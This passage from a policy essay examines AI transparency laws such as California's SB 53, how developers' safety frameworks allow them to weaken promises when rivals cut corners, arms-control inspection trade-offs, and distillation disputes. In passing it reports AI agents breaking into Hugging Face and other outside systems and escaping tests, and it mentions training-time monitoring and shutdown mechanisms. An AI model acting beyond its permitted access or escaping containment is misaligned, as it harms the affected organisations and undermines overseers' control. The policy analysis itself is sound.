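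The exemption could also make stronger disclosure laws harder to pass later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise ended. The test was whether the company had invested based on a reasonable expectation that the information would stay secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing tobacco ingredients. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that a long tradition of allowing secrecy was enough.

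Hattingh fears that transparency laws with unlimited redactions will create the same expectation among AI developers. He recommends that legislators add an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, before companies come to rely on secrecy. His argument weakens the claim that a weak disclosure law makes a stronger one easier to introduce, because by allowing redactions, the weak law may strengthen a company's case against the stronger one.

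Companies are willing to make such arguments. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). AB 2013 requires only a general summary, so companies would have far more to contest in a law that required developers to reveal how they use their best models internally.

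### What SB 53 could still achieve

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, presents SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on how California implements it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models breaking into outside databases. They expect such incidents to grow more frequent and serious.

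They see three main tasks for California. The first is to increase the number of people and organisations able to evaluate AI models independently. The second is to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and can sort the urgent reports from the rest. The third is to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which would happen largely inside the companies, where SB 53 reveals least. If California manages this, they argue, its experience could help the federal government and other countries write better rules. Many governments will want assurance that a model has been properly tested by its developers before allowing its release.

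Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. The move to the Office of Emergency Services may help implementation, since the office will need staff who understand what developers send it.

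The events of 2026 support the report's claim that evidence can change policy, but the evidence came mostly from a victim, journalists, outside researchers and a subpoena. SB 53 contributed written promises that others could check. The law would have to cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face to produce such evidence itself, and only the legislature can make that change.

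## Why a published safety promise can be lowered when rivals move

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the developer decide what to promise in it. A developer can amend a promise it finds too expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy, even if that makes the public less safe. Some of the largest developers' policies also describe how a less careful rival might affect their own safeguards. A developer can therefore lower a safeguard in response to competition without breaking a promise.

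### What four developers say about less careful rivals

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

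Google considers rivals' models when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities of other public models as one factor in decisions about misuse. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond that of the models already available. This passage includes none of OpenAI's four conditions. Google may also accept less security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if the security matches what others give similar models.

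Anthropic's promises mostly commit it to more caution when its rivals are careful or far behind. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate Anthropic's own research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A third promise isn't limited to highly capable models. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant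 effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but doesn't commit to it.

Meta's thresholds depend less on rivals. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, one way a model can receive the top risk rating, "critical", is if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matched a rival's might not meet that test. It would still be rated "high" if it could substantially contribute to an attack, and Meta would then need safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate before releasing it. Meta also defines the catastrophes it covers as ones that attackers couldn't achieve without general-purpose AI, so a rival's careless release doesn't make Meta's model look harmless by comparison. Cost can limit a different promise, because Meta commits to protecting the weights of critical models only as far as is technically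 feasible and "commercially practicable".

### How the promises changed in 2025 and 2026

Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new framework allowed it to release riskier models if they had suitable safeguards, and added the clause about rivals. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made its tests for political disinformation voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to models at the "critical" level.

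OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes much stricter isolation and monitoring of models during training. The monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These measures went beyond its existing framework, which the company was rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

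Anthropic moved away from a much firmer promise. From 2023, its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, it replaced this with plans it expects to carry out regardless of rivals and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally", because if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

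In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". If it considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison in its report. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

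Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it tightened oversight by letting the trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it clarified when a model counts as highly capable. A model doesn't qualify just because AI tools greatly speed up research, if other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic argues that the trend may then be continuing rather than accelerating. But its two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so a narrower definition also means the promises take effect later.

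Google and Meta both expanded their frameworks in April 2026. Google added a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not the most severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement, partly because of a higher security standard, but calls its governance section thin. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the company's update as broader and more rigorous. The record of these two years is therefore mixed, but Anthropic did explicitly give up its central promise because of competition.

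### Three developers and one weaker filter

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each promise a filter that stops 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. Each may lower this figure if a rival releases a comparable model with a weaker filter, provided its own filter remains stronger than the rival's and the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

| Date of change | New promise | Reason given | Deadline for publishing it |
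|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Cedar: 90 percent | The filter blocks too many legitimate biologists | 31 March |
| 12 April | Birch: 92 percent | Cedar has released a model with a weaker filter | 12 May |
| 20 May | Alder: 93 percent | Both rivals have weaker filters | 19 June |

Cedar can't invoke its clause because no rival has moved yet, but any honest justification satisfies SB 53. If all three developers amend their frameworks before weakening their filters and believe the reasons they publish, none of them breaks the law. Brennan, Kak and Myers West warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (June 2025) that weak regulation could legitimise business as usual. In this case, each developer could truthfully tell its critics that it had complied with the law throughout.

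Whether Birch and Alder have met the condition about overall risk depends on how attackers behave. Suppose an attacker makes one request to each model, and each request has an independent chance of getting through. The attacker's chance of success rises from about 3 percent originally to 12 percent after Cedar's change, 18 percent after Birch's and 23 percent after Alder's. On these assumptions, Birch and Alder together add more risk than Cedar did.

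A persistent attacker who makes 50 requests to each model would have succeeded 78 percent of the time even with the original filters. Cedar's change raises this to 99.8 percent, so the other two can add at most 0.2 percentage points. Birch could plausibly argue that serious attackers are persistent, so its weaker filter makes almost no difference. SB 53 doesn't let officials reject this argument just because they find the other assumption more realistic.

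The clauses might also have deterred Cedar. As in the repeated Careful/Fast game, the threat of a rival's response can discourage a developer from cutting its precautions, and publishing the clause lets Cedar know of that threat in advance. A clause that requires Birch to stay more careful than Cedar limits the damage if deterrence fails, but it also weakens Birch's threat, which makes failure somewhat more likely.

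### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

A developer can avoid having to amend its framework by promising very little. Suppose Alder keeps its 99 percent promise, but a researcher invents a better way to trick the filter and the score falls to 97 percent. Alder may have broken its framework without becoming any less careful. Even if the fine were small, an investigation could be expensive and embarrassing. If Alder had promised only "strong safeguards against misuse", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation.

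A precise promise can also carry little risk for the company if it is easy to keep. In Meta's example criteria for one test of requests related to biological weapons, the model must refuse or respond safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. An outsider could check these figures, but a model could meet the lower one while giving unsafe answers to 60 percent of the requests that use those methods. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater.

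Companies can also separate the promises they make to comply with the law from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A company could use this separation to keep difficult promises out of the document the law makes it follow. OpenAI did not always do this, since the risk tiers at issue in its dispute with the Midas Project were in the legal document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to voluntary policies.

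The law can't be the only reason safety policies are vague. In October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 passed, Anthropic removed several specific testing rules from its policy, including one about how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities. It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It later replaced its lists of required controls for future models with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety, because it found the lists too rigid. These technical reasons are reasonable, but outsiders can check a list more easily than they can judge an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

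### Whether publicity and legal force hold developers to their promises

Publishing a reason lets other people contest it. After Anthropic's change in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examined how far the company had broken its promises. Anthropic did not restore the old commitment, but its April revisions added that it might pause even where its formal commitments didn't require it to, and gave the trust more power over outside reviews. Criticism may have contributed to these revisions, though Anthropic described the first as mostly clarification.

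Staff may have more influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, though he is describing the success of his own strategy. If he is right, a company that weakens its framework risks losing recruits. Under SB 53, courts can penalise a company for giving a dishonest reason for the change, but not for a foolish reason honestly given.

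OpenAI deserves credit for requiring that overall risk not rise, which is a real limit. But OpenAI itself judges whether risk has risen, and the example shows how much that judgment can depend on one assumption about attackers. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust, which involves more people in the decision but doesn't specify how much risk they should accept.

Legal force works best against companies that quietly abandon their safety promises. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company's list of changes was incomplete. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to the frameworks they maintain under the law. But a company can still weaken its safety work without changing the text. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported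 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. A reorganisation that left the framework accurate would not trigger the duty to publish a change.

Anthropic's defenders argue that no company can keep a burdensome commitment that its rivals don't match. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company had bound itself to pause had misunderstood the policy. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

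The argument is plausible for long pauses, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. OpenAI's two-week pause in August and Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November have since shown that developers can withstand short delays. Neither shows whether a company could wait for many months while a competitor released better models.

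### Rules that would stop promises from falling

The least burdensome remedy would be to require notice before a developer weakens its framework. SB 53 gives developers up to 30 days after a material change to publish the revised framework, whereas Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. A law could require 60 days' notice of any weakening and let improvements take effect immediately. Birch and Alder could then object before Cedar released its weaker filter, and legislators or the press might persuade Cedar to reconsider. Cedar could still go ahead, however, and a developer that discovered one of its tests didn't work would have to keep it for another 60 days.

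A minimum standard would limit how far companies could lower their safety promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and update them regularly. The regulator could approve new techniques, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. Government examiners would check whether each company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. If the minimum were the protection a 99 percent filter provides, Cedar could use a 90 percent filter only if it showed that other safeguards made up the difference.

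This would require a regulator with the expertise to judge such claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer by itself as the industry grew, and would eventually add accredited private examiners. A rule that safety margins can never fall would also make it hard to correct an overly cautious standard.

Europe's Code of Practice sets a more flexible minimum. It requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, as METR (2025) notes in a comparison with SB 53. This avoids fixing particular tests in law but ties the standard partly to what the best developers do. If all of those developers lowered their safeguards, a company could argue that the state of the art had fallen too. The regulator could reply that those developers' earlier frameworks are evidence of what is feasible.

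A regulator could instead decide case by case whether a company may weaken a promise. Cedar would have to show that its filter really did obstruct legitimate biologists and that no better filter could solve the problem. Birch could not follow Cedar without making its own case. This process would cause delays and many disputes over what counts as a weakening. Anthropic's July revision, for instance, reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted Risk Reports, but also required the company to disclose when it redacts the public version. An official would have to decide whether to judge those changes separately or together. Companies might also avoid making new promises if they needed permission to withdraw them.

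## Why a national law does little to the rivalry between states

A rule against weakening safety promises would still apply only to developers within the legislature's jurisdiction. Transparency laws do not bind rival states, and the sceptics' last premise is that those states would therefore go on racing. But states race partly because of what they believe about each other, so a law that changed those beliefs could affect the race without binding anyone abroad.

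### How far a national law reaches

Legislators can demand documents from companies that want to do business in their territory. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a Chinese company that sold a powerful enough model in Paris would have to give the AI Office the same reports as an American one. Chinese developers want foreign customers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been making inroads in the United States, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

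When regulators require disclosure as a condition of selling in their market, they learn mainly about the models a company sells there. A developer could sell an older model in Europe, keep its best one at home and report accurately on the older one. It could also leave the market if the questions became too intrusive. If it had already released the model's weights publicly, the European Commission could ban the model but couldn't retrieve the copies people had downloaded.

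Military programmes are even harder for these laws to reach, because a laboratory that works only for its own government needs no foreign customers. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. These laws therefore reveal little about military AI even in the places that passed them.

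Outsiders learn about such programmes in other ways. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports, from a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That evidence came from work the researchers chose to publish, not from a disclosure law, and a laboratory with something important to hide probably wouldn't publish it.

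### What the missile gap shows about secrecy

A race can intensify because one side doesn't know what the other has. In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to catch up with what it believed was a large Soviet missile force, but the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles. President Eisenhower had proposed a remedy in 1955, under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air, but Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. American reconnaissance satellites began returning film that August, and their pictures did much to correct the mistake in 1961.

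Soviet leaders had a good reason to refuse Eisenhower's offer, even though their secrecy provoked the American build-up. Photographs would have shown the United States how weak the Soviet missile force was and where to bomb it.

American officials can't see into Chinese military laboratories, so they could make a similar mistake about AI, and company disclosures under Californian law wouldn't correct it. American disclosures might correct Chinese mistakes about American companies, but only about the commercial models the laws cover. Models of AI races by Armstrong and others suggest that even accurate information could make a close race worse.

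### The trade-off between inspection and security

States could instead agree to limit what they build and let each other check. Such agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides the cost of arming. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal so much that the inspecting government would rather use the information to attack or outbuild the other side than keep the agreement.

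In a simplified example, a state has agreed to limit the size of its AI training runs. Compared with complying, it gains 30 units if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if the other state catches it and the agreement collapses. If the chance of detection is q, cheating has no expected benefit when 20q ≥ 30(1 − q), or when q is at least 60 percent. If satellites and spies already provide a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating, inspectors have to add 40 percentage points.

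Suppose an agreement is worth 12 to the inspecting state, detection starts at 20 percent, and deterring cheating takes at least 60 percent. If every 10 points of detection the inspectors add also reveals information worth 2 to a government willing to break the agreement, they can add up to 60 points before breaking it becomes tempting. Any detection rate between 60 and 80 percent then satisfies both sides. But if every 10 points reveals information worth 4, they can add only 30 points. That raises detection to just 50 percent, so no level of inspection both deters cheating and keeps the inspecting state in the agreement.

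Better satellites could make the agreement workable. If they detected cheating 30 percent of the time without any cooperation, inspectors would need to add only 30 percentage points, which is just within the limit. But if undetected cheating were worth 180 instead of 30, the necessary detection rate would rise to 90 percent, which is out of reach even when inspectors learn little else. Governments might see the gain from cheating as that large if they expected automated AI research to turn a short lead into a permanent one.

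Coe and Vaynman's full model also allows for secret arming that fails and for many rounds of bargaining. In this model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Such inspection would leave both sides as well placed to respond as they would be without an agreement, and they would save the cost of racing. On this account, the main obstacle to an agreement is the other information that inspectors learn by accident.

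Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their theory well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the three settings they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

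The first obstacle may be political rather than technical, though. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open in principle to a deal before anyone can design inspections. Tense relations don't rule out a deal, since an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in bad times as well as good ones.

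### What AI inspectors would learn

How severe the trade-off is depends on what a state opens to inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and needs a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter far more sensitive places to be equally sure of catching it. AI activities similarly vary in how much access inspectors would need.

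| What a state opens | What an inspector could confirm | What the state gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | What developers have promised | Very little, since developers already publish them |
| Data centres | Roughly how much computing power exists | Locations and capacity, partly visible from outside, and possibly signs of military work |
| Model weights | What a model can do | The whole model if inspectors can copy it, or its weaknesses if they can only test it |
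| Algorithms | How efficiently a developer uses its computing power | Methods that the inspector's own country could copy |

Data centres are the closest equivalent of the nuclear plants. The largest have heavy power connections, and satellites can find many of them. A limit on total computing power might therefore need less intrusive inspection than a limit on how a state uses it. From outside, a building full of chips that answers customers' questions may look much like one that trains a military system. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be harder to monitor when the capability closely resembles something civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want an arms agreement to restrict valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

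Algorithms are at the other extreme, because an inspector who learned a better training method could take that knowledge home, and no later agreement could undo the disclosure. But if inspectors ignored algorithms, a state could keep to a limit on computing power and still advance quickly by using that power more efficiently.

Handing over a model's weights is dangerous, but a state might let inspectors query the model on a computer the state controlled. That would protect the weights, though the inspectors might discover how to deceive the model, which would be a serious problem if the state's armed forces relied on it.

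Current transparency laws fall almost entirely in the table's first row. Developers can publish safety frameworks without endangering national security because the frameworks reveal so little, but this also means the frameworks would do little to convince a suspicious government that its rival was being careful.

### Whether disclosure helps rivals copy

Opponents of mandatory transparency fear that it will help foreign competitors catch up. The dispute over distillation, in which a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them, gives some idea of how copying works in practice. In one project described in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They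 used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly. Distillation is legal and common, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that they bought premium subscriptions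 in bulk and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance, ABC News reports. China's commerce ministry had already made a counter-accusation in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

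Chinese officials were less firm in private. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. An American official familiar with the talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Public evidence shows that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the Chinese models' progress it explains.

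Almost nothing the transparency laws require would affect this kind of copying. A distiller needs answers from a model, and any paying customer can get them. A transparency report might show that a model is unusually good at chemistry, but a distiller could find that out in an afternoon of testing. Accordingly, the agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence about campaigns. Explaining these defences in detail would help people evade them, but SB 53 lets developers redact such explanations to protect cybersecurity.

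A transparency law might even expose some distillation. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data to develop their systems. A foreign developer offering a model to Californians would have to disclose this too, but not in enough detail to settle a dispute about theft, and a company willing to hide behind resellers might not answer honestly.

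The fear of copying applies much better to laws that don't yet exist. If a legislature required developers to publish their training methods, foreign competitors could use them. The objection is serious for that kind of law, but weak for laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports.

### How the rivalry shapes the laws

Competition between countries also affects which transparency laws get passed and survive. In 2025, the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most AI regulation by US states, as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that companies facing different rules in every state would lose ground to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and supporters failed that autumn to attach a ban to the annual defence bill.

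President Trump made the same argument in an executive order on 11 December 2025, which said that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and restrict some broadband funding for states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and asked advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

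An executive order can't repeal a state statute. New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois passed its own law in the summer. But the threat of litigation and lost funding may discourage other legislatures, and it gives developers another argument when they ask for weaker terms.

There is little reason to think these laws endanger an American lead. If compliance took 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, it would cost a company with $2 billion in revenue $10 million a year, or 0.5 percent of its revenue. It needn't delay a release, because the company can publish the required documents on the same day. Most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one set of documents would satisfy most of their requirements.

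The argument also conflicts with the sceptics' claim that transparency laws are too weak to change how fast a developer moves, since laws that weak could not make a country lose the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason to doubt the argument when he said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, requiring developers to produce a few documents is unlikely to end the United States' lead.

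Supporters of preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) have a better case about the future. Other states could adopt safety standards that contradict each other, or require audits under incompatible rules. A single federal law would prevent this and could require more disclosure than the states do. But Congress could also override the state laws and put little or nothing in their place.

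### What exists between states

Governments have begun to discuss AI risks with each other, but so far they have mostly agreed to talk rather than to accept limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent said he hoped for a shared way to report risks and an exchange of standards for testing models (ifeng, 2026, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*).

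Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The financial news site BigGo Finance went further with its headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but that is weak evidence that either government has accepted a binding limit. The rivalry continued. Washington had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

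The Paris Call for AI safety and security, signed on 9 November 2026, is closer to an international transparency agreement. Its text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers that sign commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Governments promise confidential whistleblowing channels open to employees and "other relevant stakeholders", a wider group than SB 53 protects.

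The passage on incidents is also broader than California's law. In it, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents, and about early signs of serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit that description, although nobody was hurt. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they don't promise to report such incidents.

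The list of signatories has grown and changed slightly. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives an early list of six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's list has nine governments and nine companies:

| | On the Dutch list | Not on it |
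|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | United States, China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, and the six Chinese developers in the American advisory |

The two governments whose rivalry matters most are missing from the Call, so it can do little to reassure either about the other. It also has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. Outside evaluation is to take place "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decline it. Signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little in California, where the law sets no minimum level of safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French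 organisation CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants an arrangement with wider membership and independent checks. He warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up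 guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres has no power to impose any of this. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. The request for states to be open about near misses is still useful, because this information helps others avoid accidents and often reveals little of military value. A government could describe how an AI agent escaped from a test without explaining how the developer trained it.

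### Whether domestic reporting prepares for an agreement

National transparency laws might help indirectly, by building institutions that a verified agreement would need. For example, before an American official can use the American–Chinese incident channel to warn China, the company involved has to tell the government, and someone has to decide whether the incident is serious. SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass company reports to the federal government. But its definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that officials did not count the attack on Hugging Face. Under the same definition, the first notice of a similar attack on a Chinese company might come from the victim.

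Domestic rules also give officials practice in skills that an international inspectorate would need. New York will keep a list of large frontier developers, Illinois will need auditors who can read technical evidence without leaking it, and Europe's AI Office is learning to test models. An inspectorate would also need common definitions, and the American states and South Korea already use the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

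Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a domestic transparency law could make international inspection less risky. They expect inspection to be safer for a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, because much about it is already public and its sites contain fewer military secrets. The more American companies disclose at home, the less a foreign inspector would learn by accident. However, this makes inspection easier only for the country that opens up. The Chinese government keeps its companies' safety assessments confidential, so it would have more to lose from the same inspection. The American advantage would also shrink if the armed forces ran secret work in the same data centres as commercial models.

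Reports to a domestic regulator do not replace inspection. A Chinese official has little reason to trust what an American company tells an American agency, and the reverse is equally true. An agreement on computing power would also have to count developers' stocks of chips and the size of each training run, but current laws do not require developers to report either.

Preparation would be most useful if an opportunity for an agreement appeared suddenly. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a study of arms control between adversaries, argues that the uncertainty following a change of leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible. Countries that already had working definitions, trained evaluators and secure ways to handle company secrets could then act faster. In the United States, the federal government would have to negotiate the agreement, but individual states have so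 far imposed most of the reporting duties. If Congress or the courts removed those duties without a federal replacement, American negotiators would know less about their own country's developers.

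## Stronger measures that would act on the incentives directly

The state laws do little to reduce what a developer gains by hurrying, because their fines are too small and the reports they require are too general. Some researchers want companies to share so much of their work that being ahead would bring little reward. Several members of Congress would instead let officials block a dangerous model or limit how quickly a company improves its models.

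### Publishing almost all AI research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed "total research transparency" in *AI 2040*, its plan for governing advanced AI. Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had earlier wanted companies to publish their internal test scores and safety arguments. Under the new plan, they would also publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They would keep secret the models' weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material.

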